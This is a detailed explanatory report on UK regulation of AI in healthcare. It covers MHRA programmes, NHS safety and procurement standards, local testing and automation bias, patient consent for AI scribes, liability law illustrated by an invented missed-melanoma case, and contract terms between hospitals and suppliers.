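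The Department of Health and Social Care is giving Phase 3 £3.6 million over three years from April 2026. That is £1.2 million a year, only slightly more than Phase 2 received, so the main gain is time. Technical experts had told the programme's evaluators that testing needed six to twelve months, but Phase 2 had allowed about five. The evaluators also heard repeatedly that participants wanted the lessons turned into guidance.

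Phase 3, which focuses on monitoring after launch, has been open for applications since 6 October 2026, and the MHRA held a webinar for applicants on 22 October. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, manufacturers, academics and developers of related tools can all apply, so a company that sells monitoring software could take part. The MHRA will name the participants once they have joined.

On 23 November, the MHRA and NICE launched a separate AI in Mental Health Airlock, which is also taking applications. It will explore ways to manage the risks of AI in mental health, where makers of therapy chatbots can often certify their own products.

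### How monitoring fails

Missing diagnoses usually make a device look more accurate than it is, as in the wrist example. One warning sign is a hospital recording fewer true cases than in earlier years despite similar patient numbers. If sensitivity is close to 100%, the company should also ask how the hospital looks for missed cases.

Under-reporting makes a device look safer than it is. Busy staff may correct an error without reporting it, or may not realise that the software caused it. The company should suspect under-reporting if a large hospital sends no reports, or if similar hospitals report at very different rates. A sudden increase in reports can also mislead, because staff report more after training or a news story even if the device has not changed.

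Silent updates are harder to interpret because they can make a product better or worse. Many products depend on a language model that another company runs and may change without notice. Companies in Phase 2 told the MHRA that such models can change a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a particular event. A typical sign is an abrupt change at every hospital on the same day, such as longer notes or more suggested diagnoses, when the manufacturer has not released an update. A problem with one hospital's scanner would appear only at that hospital. The manufacturer can protect itself by using a fixed version of the model, requiring notice of changes in its contract, and running the same set of test cases every week.

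Human checking can also weaken even if the software stays the same. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision on real notes, or roughly one error in 90, and workshop participants expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. More errors would then reach patients, but incident reports might fall because staff noticed fewer of the errors. Shorter review times and fewer edits are possible signs of weaker checking, though staff may just have become faster.

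Using one AI system to check another is only partly helpful. The Safe Summarisation work confirmed that a language model's assessment of the summaries was insufficient unless clinicians calibrated it.

### The cost to small companies

Micro and small businesses made up 76% of applicants to Phase 2, so the cost of monitoring falls largely on companies with few staff. Predictions that the new rules will impose low or ruinous costs are guesses until the MHRA publishes the results of its survey on the costs and benefits of the draft Regulations.

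Calculating the statistics takes little effort. Confirming the 200 fractures in the example would take a specialist 50 hours at 15 minutes each, but finding the missed cases and negotiating access to records at four hospitals could take months. Much of this work is the same for a company with ten employees as for a multinational. ABHI argues that regulatory uncertainty also puts responsible companies at a commercial disadvantage, because they spend money on compliance that less careful competitors do not.

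But a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 86% would mean 600 more missed fractures for every 10,000 patients who have one. A missed fracture harms a patient just as much when the manufacturer is small, so an exemption based on company size would be hard to defend. It makes more sense to vary the requirements with the harm an error could cause and the number of patients exposed. Software that could miss a cancer warrants continuous measurement, while a tool that formats reports may need only a log of complaints.

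Shared NHS data would reduce the cost most without lowering the standard, because small companies would no longer each have to build links to every hospital. Until such data is available, a company should negotiate access to outcome data before a hospital starts using its product. It will have less leverage once the contract is signed, and it may be unable to reconstruct the results of the first few months.

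## Adopting AI in a hospital or GP practice

Hospitals and GP practices that use AI have their own duties, most of which already apply. The table lists the duties in England in the order a provider would meet them, alongside what the accepted recommendations would add. The numbered regulations are the standards of care that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces. The only addition with a date is the 2027 consultation on classification.

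| Step | Position now | What the accepted recommendations would add |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI in use | No specific duty, but Regulation 17 requires good governance | Self-assessment with an AI readiness toolbox |
| Check regulatory status | Regulation 12 requires safe equipment | A clearer definition of a device and new risk classes |
| Buy | Suppliers complete a standard NHS assessment form | Contracts that state each side's risk controls |
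| Assess clinical risk | Safety standard DCB0160 applies | Tools tailored to particular medical products |
| Test locally | Part of managing risk under DCB0160 | Access to other providers' methods |
| Train staff | CQC expects trained and confident users | Clearer product information and designs that suit users |
| Tell patients | Data protection law and Regulation 9 require suitable information | A consistent approach across the health system |
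| Monitor | Regulation 17 covers the monitoring of outputs | Regular performance reports on devices |
| Stop | Regulation 12 requires safe care | Better warnings from manufacturers about falling performance |

### Finding out what is already in use

A provider may use more AI than its managers have bought. A supplier can add a summary feature to an existing record system in a routine update, and a doctor can paste a letter into a free chatbot. A useful list of AI products therefore starts with asking staff what they use, preferably with a promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering. The list should give each product's version, stated purpose, actual use and a named person in charge. The most important finding is often a difference between stated purpose and actual use, such as a department using software on children when the manufacturer tested it only on adults.

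The provider can then look up each medical device on the MHRA's public register, though makers of class I devices usually declare their own compliance. If the product falls outside device law, as many note-taking tools do, no approved body has examined it, so the provider's own safety assessment matters more.

### Buying, and the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are the NHS's baseline for buying digital products in England. They cover clinical safety, data protection, security, usability and whether the product can exchange data with other systems. The supplier fills in a form and the buyer reviews it. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* says this is best practice and not legally required, although a supplier that refuses will struggle to sell to the NHS.

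According to NHS England's *How DTAC works*, a new version of the DTAC form came out on 24 February 2026, and buyers and suppliers were to stop using the old one before 6 April. The old form is therefore out of date for new purchases, but purchases already under way could continue on it, according to techUK's *Event roundup DTAC reform*. The new form has 25% fewer questions, and NHS England plans to revise the criteria again after it finishes reviewing the clinical safety standards.

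HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create "simpler, more trusted pathway"* (2026) reports that one of the cuts is the requirement for the supplier's clinical safety officer to take training provided by NHS Digital. A buyer of a high-risk product should ask what training and experience that person has instead. NHS England allows supplementary questions if they do not duplicate the form.

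A completed form shows that a product meets minimum standards, but the buyer still has to decide whether it is worth the money. The Health Innovation Network argued that AI assessments should include cost-effectiveness and the effect on the wider system, which it saw as a gap in the current rules. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, made a similar point about AI scribes, which write up consultations. It said the NHS knows something about the minutes saved but very little about "what those minutes enable" (quoted in Healthwatch England, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026).

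The contract is the best place to settle who does what after the sale. The Health Innovation Network considers poorly defined responsibility a bigger risk than shared responsibility, and wants roles that do not overlap. A hospital could require notice before any update, access to performance data, and a right to suspend the product without penalty. It should also read the indemnity guidance from NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England.

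### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Two NHS standards govern the clinical safety of health software in England, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as legally required. The service also tells providers not to adopt technology that fails the standards.

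DCB0129 requires the maker to assess the clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, normally a registered clinician with training in risk management. DCB0160 requires the provider to check that the maker has done this and then assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. The provider cannot rely on the maker's assessment alone, because the maker does not know how many staff work on a Sunday or which record system the provider uses.

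Suppose a GP practice wants software that reads patients' online requests and ranks them by urgency. The practice's clinical safety officer would keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the practice will do about it. One entry might look like this:

- Hazard: the software ranks a request from a patient with chest pain as routine.
- Possible causes: the patient describes the pain as indigestion, or the summary leaves out the second half of the message.
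- Possible harm: the patient has a heart attack while waiting for an appointment.
- Controls: the online form directs anyone with chest pain to emergency care, and a clinician reads every original message by noon.
- Remaining risk: the officer rates the severity and likelihood with these controls in place, and a named partner decides whether the practice can accept the result.

The second control works only if a clinician has time to read every message. If the practice bought the software to avoid that reading, it has to find another control or decide against the product.

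NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both published in 2018. NHS England has not replaced either, but a consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, the day after the Commission reported. HTN reports that NHS England asked whether other risk management standards should replace them. One reason for the review is that developers now release software in short cycles, whereas the standards date from a time of large, infrequent releases. In the consultation, NHS England also raised the possibility of risk-based tiers, which would fit the Commission's approach. For now, a provider should comply with the 2018 versions and keep its documents easy to adapt.

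### Testing locally

A product that performed well elsewhere may not work with a provider's own patients and computers. The practice in the example could test the software for a month by having doctors triage requests as usual, without seeing its rankings, and compare their decisions with the rankings afterwards.

A trial can expose faulty connections between systems. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), one patient says that information entered several times in an AI triage system did not seem to reach the GP, resulting in "things being missed". The account does not show whether the software, the display or a hurried doctor was at fault. A practice could find out by sending test messages through the system and checking what appears on the doctor's screen.

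A local trial is much worse at measuring rare errors. If the practice receives 40 truly urgent requests in the month and the software misses two, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. Pooling results with other practices would narrow that range, and the Commission's proposed repository of providers' methods could at least save each practice from designing its own test.

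### How much a clinician's check is worth

Many suppliers and hospitals rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. CQC also expects human oversight, but its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* lists reasons oversight can fail. Staff may lack the training to check outputs, mistakes can be hard to spot, and checking can add to the workload.

A randomised trial in Pakistan suggests that even trained doctors with plenty of time are poor at catching errors in AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases each, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice given to half of the doctors, on three of the six cases.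 These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The trial was small and used written cases, so the figure will not carry over to an NHS clinic. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a provider would tolerate. However, such frequent errors should have made the doctors more suspicious than users of a reliable tool would be. The doctors also had 75 minutes for six cases, which is longer per case than a typical GP appointment, and they had no patients waiting.

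A GP who sees 30 patients a day and spends one minute checking each AI-written note must find half an hour a day for checking. Suppose a practice produces 150 notes a day and one in 50 contains a serious error, which makes about three errors a day. If the GPs catch 90% of them, an error reaches the record roughly every three days. If tired GPs catch only half, three reach it every two days. These rates are invented, but they show why a hospital should measure how many errors its staff catch before it counts their checking as a safeguard.

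Several measures can strengthen the check. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the software's answer. A note-taking tool can link each statement to the part of the conversation that supports it, and a manager can include known errors in a training exercise to see who finds them. For high-risk uses, the provider also needs a safeguard that does not depend on the same person, who may be tired, such as a second reader or an automatic alert for certain symptoms.

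Product design also matters, which is why the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) welcomed a recommendation that has had little attention from lawyers. As HSSIB describes it, the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people behave when they use equipment. For example, people soon stop reading a warning that appears on every screen. If the MHRA produces good guidance, hospitals will have less to correct through training.

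### Telling patients

Patients want to know when clinicians use AI in their care. The government's October announcement included what the MHRA called new commitments to keep patients informed, and the Commission proposed a proportionate approach. Neither has yet produced a detailed rule on what kind of notice each use of AI needs. The law already requires providers to explain how they use personal data, and the CQC expects patients to have appropriate information about the role of AI in their care.

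"Proportionate" could sensibly mean that the effort should depend on how much the software could affect the individual patient and whether the patient can use the information.

A low-risk example is software that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need next week. It makes no decision about any particular patient, so a plain description on the hospital's website and in its privacy notice should be enough. Putting a leaflet at every bedside would not give patients any information they could act on.

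The GP triage software is a high-risk example because a wrong ranking could delay urgent treatment. Before patients submit a request, the practice should tell them that software will help to rank it and whether a clinician will also read it. The practice should also explain what to do if symptoms get worse, and offer a telephone or face-to-face route. CQC expects non-digital routes where people need them. If the software made significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, data protection law would require further safeguards.

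AI scribes fall between the two and have caused the most argument about consent. Healthwatch England commissioned YouGov to poll a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults in April 2026, after patients told local Healthwatch groups that scribes were putting errors in their records. Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* reports that 81% of respondents wanted health professionals to ask for explicit consent before using a scribe.

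Providers have good reason to ask patients before using an AI scribe. A scribe processes a private conversation, and some patients may say less about abuse, addiction or sexual health if they think a company's software is listening. It is also practical to let patients refuse, because the doctor can type the note instead. In February, Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reported a Patients Association survey in which only 10% of patients had been told about AI in their care. That figure is hard to interpret because patients who were not told may not know whether anyone used AI, but it suggests that providers cannot assume their posters and privacy notices have informed patients.

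One argument against asking every time is workload. If the explanation takes 30 seconds, a GP who sees 30 patients a day spends 15 minutes on it, which could use up much of the time the scribe saves. Repeated requests can also cause notice fatigue, as cookie banners do. A patient who has agreed to five harmless tools may agree to the sixth without listening. Consent also means little if the patient can't refuse, for instance when a hospital's only scanner uses AI to reconstruct its images.

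Providers should therefore ask permission when a tool records a conversation and the patient can refuse without getting worse care. They could note the answer in the patient's record and ask again only when the use changes. For other tools, clear information suited to the effect on the patient is more honest than a consent form the patient cannot refuse. The poll supports asking about scribes, but it does not show that patients want a form for every algorithm.

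National bodies could take some of this work off individual practices. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes a public dialogue in March 2026 whose participants wanted national checks on data security, staff training and accuracy. Newton's Tree, the monitoring company, commissioned the dialogue and would gain from such checks. The finding is still plausible, because a patient in a ten-minute appointment cannot judge whether a scribe is accurate.

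### Monitoring a product and stopping its use

The provider should decide before launch what it will monitor and what result would make it stop using the tool. The triage practice could check 50 randomly chosen requests a month against a doctor's ranking, and review every emergency admission that followed a "routine" result. The random sample would pick up errors nobody had reported. If the practice finds a serious fault, it should tell the manufacturer, report the problem through the Yellow Card scheme and look for patients whom earlier errors may have affected.

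A named person on each shift should have authority to switch the product off, and staff need to know how to work without it. Working without it may be harder than it sounds. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It covered only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

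This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or different patients, may explain part of the fall. The fall is still a good reason for hospitals to have staff work regularly without the software, because a backup procedure that nobody has practised for two years is unlikely to be safe when the software fails.

### AI readiness, and who would inspect it

The health departments could build on an existing framework and checklist when they write the Commission's readiness toolbox. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Shaping safer AI adoption* describes both, which researchers refined in workshops with the public and professionals. The framework separates readiness to decide on a product from readiness to implement it. A hospital with a capable purchasing committee but no trained ward staff would do well on the first part and badly on the second.

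The Commission had also considered a formal test of providers' readiness for AI. Patient Safety Learning's *Trusts could face 'AI readiness' test* reports from the Commission's minutes that discussion papers proposed accrediting providers with high levels of readiness, so that they could offer patients earlier access to AI. HTN describes the toolbox in the final report as being for self-assessment, but staged authorisation would still depend on providers that can demonstrate their readiness. A trust that wants early access has a reason to rate itself generously, so an outside check would be justified for that purpose, though self-assessment should be enough for a low-risk scheduling tool.

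The government did not name a body to inspect AI readiness in its October commitments, so providers may have to wait for the roadmap to find out. In England, CQC is the most likely choice, because it already inspects providers and can act under its existing regulations if AI makes care unsafe. CQC said in May that it would use the Commission's work and, with other regulators, develop ways to monitor AI readiness. It does not approve individual technologies, and using AI does not by itself raise or lower a provider's rating.

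A provider in England should prepare to show CQC its list of AI products, safety assessments and record of problems. CQC published new draft assessment frameworks in March 2026 that refer to AI where appropriate, and it may add guidance for particular sectors. A readiness test designed for CQC would not automatically apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

### New duties without staff or money

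HSSIB supported the Commission's emphasis on shared responsibility, and its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that managing the safety of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals, and Benneyworth said the safety implications are not fully understood. Hospitals are already using these products, so they should check their own notes for errors without waiting for the findings.

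Shared responsibility costs providers money, and some were already behind on their existing duties. According to the news aggregator Mediformatica, a council of clinical safety officers warned in January 2025 that healthcare organisations' past failure to comply with digital safety standards could put patients at risk. An organisation that has not completed safety assessments for its older systems will find it hard to add continuous monitoring of AI.

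Equipment is a further expense. The King's Fund, a health think tank, reports that many NHS providers leading AI development find cloud computing expensive, especially for large sets of images, and are installing their own servers instead. Partnerships with universities can supply computing power, but providers then have to negotiate complicated data-sharing agreements.

The staffing problem grows with the number of products. If each product needs half a day a week from a clinical safety officer, a hospital with 40 products needs four full-time officers. A GP practice with three products needs a day and a half a week, which it could probably afford only by sharing an officer with its neighbours.

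The new funding in the government's October announcement was for the AI Airlock, which will help the MHRA and participating companies but does not pay for hospitals to train staff and test products. James Frith, the health innovation minister, said the government wants technology to "give staff more time to focus on patients". If AI does save time, the savings could eventually cover the cost of supervising it, but hospitals have to do the training and testing first. Until the government funds that work, a provider's safest course is to buy only as many AI products as its staff can monitor.

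## Deciding who is liable when AI contributes to harm

The UK has no liability statute for AI, so a harmed patient has to rely on general law. The patient can claim in negligence, which requires proof that somebody was careless, or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. The patient cannot sue the software itself because it has no legal personality. The law described here is mainly that of England and Wales; Scotland has its own law of negligence, with a similar test for doctors.

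Liability to pay damages is separate from regulatory responsibility. The MHRA can prosecute a manufacturer that fails to report a serious incident, but the patient gets no money from the prosecution. A court can award damages against a company that has broken no regulation. A breach of a safety standard may help a patient show carelessness, but the patient must still prove that the breach caused the injury. The stronger enforcement powers the Commission recommended for the MHRA would therefore not compensate anyone.

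### Clinicians and providers

A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their view stands up to logical analysis. This is the Bolam test, and a later case, Bolitho, added the proviso. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that the test will remain central when a doctor has used AI. A court would hear expert evidence about the particular task and consider any regulatory guidelines. A doctor who did not understand the tool, or did not oversee its outputs, would risk being found negligent.

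Doctors could also be negligent for not using AI. Clyde & Co gives the example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. The more hospitals adopt such a system, the harder it will be to find responsible experts who would not have used it.

Under vicarious liability, an NHS trust must pay for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. The trust can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to train staff. It also has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains liable if it hands part of their care to a contractor who is careless. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. The patient would still need to show that someone was careless, because a non-delegable duty is normally a duty to ensure that care is taken, not a guarantee that the AI will be right.

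NHS Resolution published guidance on these questions on the day the Commission reported. It says that the courts have not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools, and that patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer. Its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims about care that involves AI, even if an employee used an unapproved tool, as long as they used it for NHS patients and as part of their job. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

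An employed hospital doctor will therefore rarely pay damages personally, though a complaint or an investigation by the General Medical Council can seriously damage a career. Doctors need their own cover for private work. A similar state scheme covers GP practices for NHS work, but they can still be sued. NHS England warns in its guidance on AI scribes that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*.

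### Manufacturers

A patient can sue a manufacturer in negligence for careless design, testing or warnings, but most of the evidence will be in the company's files. The 1987 Act removes the need to prove carelessness. The patient must instead show that the product was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the injury. The manufacturer has several defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The right to claim under the Act ends ten years after the manufacturer supplied the product.

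The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it may not cover AI software. Clyde & Co thinks that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify but that a chatbot used by a clinician might not. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports that software has been held not to be a product under the Act. The Taskforce says only that the Act may not readily apply to AI outside a tangible product. A patient could therefore have a claim under the Act over software built into a scanner but not over the same software downloaded by the hospital.

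### A missed melanoma (invented)

Suppose a hospital trust uses software that ranks photographs of moles as urgent or routine. In March, the maker releases a new version over the internet and announces it by email, but nobody at the trust records the update. In April, the software ranks a patient's mole as routine, and the dermatologist accepts the ranking without opening the photograph. In December, another doctor finds a melanoma that has spread. The maker later runs the old version on the same photograph, and that version ranks the mole as urgent.

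| Defendant | What the patient must prove, besides causation | Fact most likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No responsible body of dermatologists would have accepted the ranking without looking | Whether the trust's procedure required doctors to open the photograph |
| Trust, for its own systems | A competent trust would have recorded the update and acted on it | What the maker's email said |
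| Maker, in negligence | The maker tested the new version carelessly or gave poor warnings | The test results before release |
| Maker, under the 1987 Act | The software is a "product" and was defective | How the maker supplied it, and the new version's error rate |

If the procedure required doctors to open every photograph, the doctor's failure to do so would be hard to defend. The patient would also have to show that a competent dermatologist would have found the mole suspicious enough to act on. If the trust had told doctors to rely on the tool when it ranked a case as routine, and the tool's stated purpose allowed this, experts might well say they would have done the same, and the claim against the doctor would probably fail.

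**The trust.** If the doctor was negligent, the trust pays, and the patient doesn't have to prove anything about the update. Otherwise the patient has to show that recording the update would have made a difference. If the email mentioned only "minor fixes", a trust that recorded the update would probably have carried on as before. If the email said the new version performed worse on photographs from certain cameras, a competent trust would have tested the software or told doctors to check for themselves.

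**The maker.** One missed cancer does not make the software defective. If the maker says the tool finds 95% of melanomas, users should expect it to miss five in every 100. The old version's correct answer proves little, because the new version may find cancers that the old one missed. A fall in the detection rate from 95% to 88% across a large set of photographs would be much better evidence of a defect. But this software was downloaded, so the maker would argue that it is not a product. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to prove careless testing instead.

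The patient must also prove, against every defendant, that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better outcome. Suppose treatment in April had an 80% chance of curing the cancer, and by December the chance was 30%. The patient would probably have been cured with treatment in April, so the court would award full compensation for the lost cure. If the chance in April had been only 45%, the patient would get nothing for the lost cure, but might get some compensation for extra pain or treatment. The House of Lords took this approach in 2005 in *Gregg v Scott*, another case of delayed cancer diagnosis.

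Causation will be harder to prove if nobody can recreate what the AI would have produced had it been used properly. The maker should therefore keep old versions, and the trust should record which one it is using at any given time, as NHS Resolution advises. NHS Resolution also advises trusts to document why staff followed or overrode the AI. Clyde & Co suggests that clinicians who consult a chatbot also note the prompt and why they agreed with the answer.

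If the trust and the maker are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. Suppose damages are £500,000 and a court holds the maker 40% responsible. The trust could pay the patient in full and recover £200,000 from the maker under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the maker was also liable to the patient. The doubt about whether makers are liable for software can therefore leave the NHS out of pocket too.

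It is also possible that nobody is liable. The doctor may have relied on the tool reasonably, the trust may have managed it properly, and the maker may have tested it with care. If the software is also not legally a product, the patient bears the loss.

### Can existing law cope?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, thinks English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI and does not need a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). It published its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement, drafted by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. It is guidance and does not bind judges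 (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

The final version keeps most of the January draft but covers non-delegable duties and "material contribution" in more detail, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Material contribution can help a patient when several causes combined to produce one injury and medical science cannot separate their effects. For example, a wrong AI output and a shortage of nurses might both have delayed treatment for the same infection. The patient may then succeed by proving that the negligent cause contributed more than trivially to the damage.

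The Taskforce's view is convincing on negligence, because judges have adapted negligence law to new technology for a century and could decide most of the melanoma case with existing tests. The view is less convincing on product liability, because judges have less freedom to extend a definition that Parliament wrote.

Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors against claims, argues that the present law leaves clinicians carrying the risk. Patients may accuse them of negligence for rejecting good AI advice, and clinicians who follow bad advice may become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system they do not control. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims* quotes Sarah Townley, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, as saying that manufacturers and suppliers are "likely to be shielded" from the usual rules on defective products.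 Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* calls for legislation that would, among other things, protect the NHS and clinicians from the cost of claims when a defective AI product causes the harm.

Medical Protection would save money if more liability moved to manufacturers, but its point about the 1987 Act is sound, since the Taskforce sees the same problem. The claim that clinicians carry the risk needs qualification, because the Bolam test protects reasonable reliance on a tool and NHS indemnity pays for most mistakes in NHS work. The financial risk falls mainly on the NHS and clinicians in private practice, or on the patient when nobody can be shown to be at fault.

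Browne Jacobson took a position closer to Medical Protection's in a September newsletter for malpractice insurers, calling the uncertainty over liability "systemic" and telling readers that "reform is coming". A year earlier, the firm's *AI in the healthcare sphere* (O'Reilly and Parry, 2025) had already urged caution about AI in negligence claims. The firm is particularly concerned about the standard of care, informed consent, and insurance policies that do not mention AI.

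Browne Jacobson's forecast of reform is reasonable, but some of its evidence is weak. The firm relied on the Taskforce's statement, which it described as still to come, and the final version found little need for new law. The Law Commission's proposals are better evidence. The firm also reported that 77% to 88% of respondents to the call for evidence found the law insufficient or saw "significant gaps". The survey option it described as "significant gaps" did not include the word "significant" and said that existing laws work for most cases but leave some uncertainty.

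### What respondents wanted, and what the government undertook

The MHRA found that 75% of patients and the public called existing liability law unfit for AI, as did 50% of healthcare professionals and 49% of providers. Among industry respondents, 62% chose the milder option, that the law has gaps, and 14% thought the law sufficient.

Respondents disagreed about who should be liable. Some chose the professional who makes the final decision, some the provider that deploys the system, and others the manufacturer. Many wanted each party to be liable for the risks it can control. This principle would not settle the melanoma case by itself, because the manufacturer controlled the update, the trust controlled the procedure, and the doctor could have opened the photograph.

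Commission members agreed early on that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In its final report, the Commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming a liability sink and said that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage, Medical Protection reported.

The government accepted the Commission's recommendations on redress and on contracts that divide risk controls, but it has announced only that it will work with partners on better routes to redress. The Commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law, which disappointed Medical Protection. Accepting all 44 recommendations therefore does not commit ministers to changing the 1987 Act. The health department separately told Pulse that it would review Medical Protection's proposals.

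### The Law Commission's review

Any change to the 1987 Act is more likely to come from the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose". A consultation opened on 8 October 2026, two days after the government's response on healthcare AI, and closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists the provisional proposals, several of which would affect the melanoma case:

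- "Product" would include software and AI systems, whether the supplier delivers them on a device or by download. This would remove the maker's first line of defence.
- In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the maker proved otherwise.
- The ten-year limit would restart after the producer substantially modified the product, and would rise to 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. NHS Resolution warns that the present law may not cover delayed harm.

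Manufacturers would keep their existing defences, adapted for digital products. They would face more claims but have a clearer basis for pricing insurance. A claim would still require a defect, either proved or presumed, so manufacturers would not have to pay for every wrong answer.

None of these proposals is law. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Ministers would then have to decide which recommendations to accept, and Parliament would have to legislate for them. A supplier or hospital that signs a three-year contract now should expect the present Act to apply for most of that time and include a clause that lets either side reopen the terms if the law changes. Responses to the proposals are due by 14 January.

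### Contract terms to settle now

A contract can deal with much of the uncertainty between the provider and the supplier. The compromises in the table are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Term | The supplier will want | The provider will want | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A narrow purpose and no liability outside it | A purpose that matches what staff will really do | A list of permitted patients, settings and human checks |
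| Notice of updates | Freedom to release at any time | Advance notice and a right to refuse | 30 days' notice of changes that could affect results, with faster release of safety fixes |
| Access to logs | Secrecy for its model | Every input, output and setting | The output and version number for each patient, kept long enough for late claims |
| Monitoring data | Patient outcomes, to improve the product | Results from every site | Agreed measures, shared quarterly within data protection law |
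| Indemnities | A low cap and no cover for misuse | Full repayment of claims caused by the product | A separate, higher cap for injury claims, with each side paying for what it controls |
| Insurance | To rely on its existing policy | Proof that the policy covers AI | A yearly certificate, and cover that continues after the contract ends |
| Suspension | Payment unless the provider proves a fault | A right to stop at once without penalty | An immediate stop on reasonable suspicion, with fees paused during the investigation |

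The indemnity will probably be the hardest term to agree. If the supplier caps it at one year's fees of £100,000, a trust that pays a £500,000 claim could be £400,000 short. Medical Protection told an Irish consultation that some suppliers go further and exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). NHS Resolution warns that trusts that agree to carry the risk themselves could take on additional liability.

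A good indemnity also avoids the doubt over whether software is a product under the 1987 Act. In the melanoma case, if the maker had promised to repay claims caused by an update, the trust could recover from the maker under the contract even if the software was not a product.

An unlimited indemnity from a ten-person company may be worth no more than the company's insurance. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor excludes losses from AI. Many liability policies cover claims made during the policy period, but a patient may not discover a missed cancer for years, so the provider should check that cover will continue if the supplier changes insurer or closes.

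Notice of updates can also work against the provider, because a trust's failure to act on a clear warning becomes evidence of negligence. The trust should therefore ask for notices that separate clinical changes from cosmetic ones, and have them sent to a mailbox that someone checks every day.

The patient is not a party to the contract. It cannot remove the trust's duty of care, and the supplier cannot use it to exclude liability to the patient for negligently caused injury or under the 1987 Act. If the trust is liable, it must pay the patient even if the supplier is insolvent and cannot honour the indemnity. If only the supplier is liable, the patient depends on the supplier's assets and insurance. The law lets a patient claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer, so the insurance clause may be the only term of the contract that determines whether the patient is paid.

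## Using AI to develop medicines, and gaining access to patient data

The government's response contains little about drug companies' use of AI to choose which molecules to test. Its headline promise, as Bone quotes it, concerns "AI device regulation". Most AI in drug development is not a device because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat a particular patient. Medicines law, research approvals and data protection law matter more to these companies.

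### Which rules apply to which use

The table sorts the main uses in Great Britain. Its last column is based on HTN's account of the Commission's recommendations, nearly all of which concern devices and the organisations that use them.

| Use of AI | Does device law apply? | Main other rules | Do the 44 recommendations reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | No | Data protection law, if it uses patient records | No |
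| Trial design, such as estimating how many patients are needed | No | Clinical trials law and ethics approval | Only through clearer guidance on research rules |
| Searching records for patients who meet a trial's criteria | Usually not | Research approval, confidentiality and data protection law | Only through clearer guidance on research rules |
| Predicting who will respond, to decide who gets a treatment in a trial | Usually yes | Clinical trials law and ethics approval | Yes |
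| Evidence in an application to license a medicine | No | Human Medicines Regulations 2012 | No |
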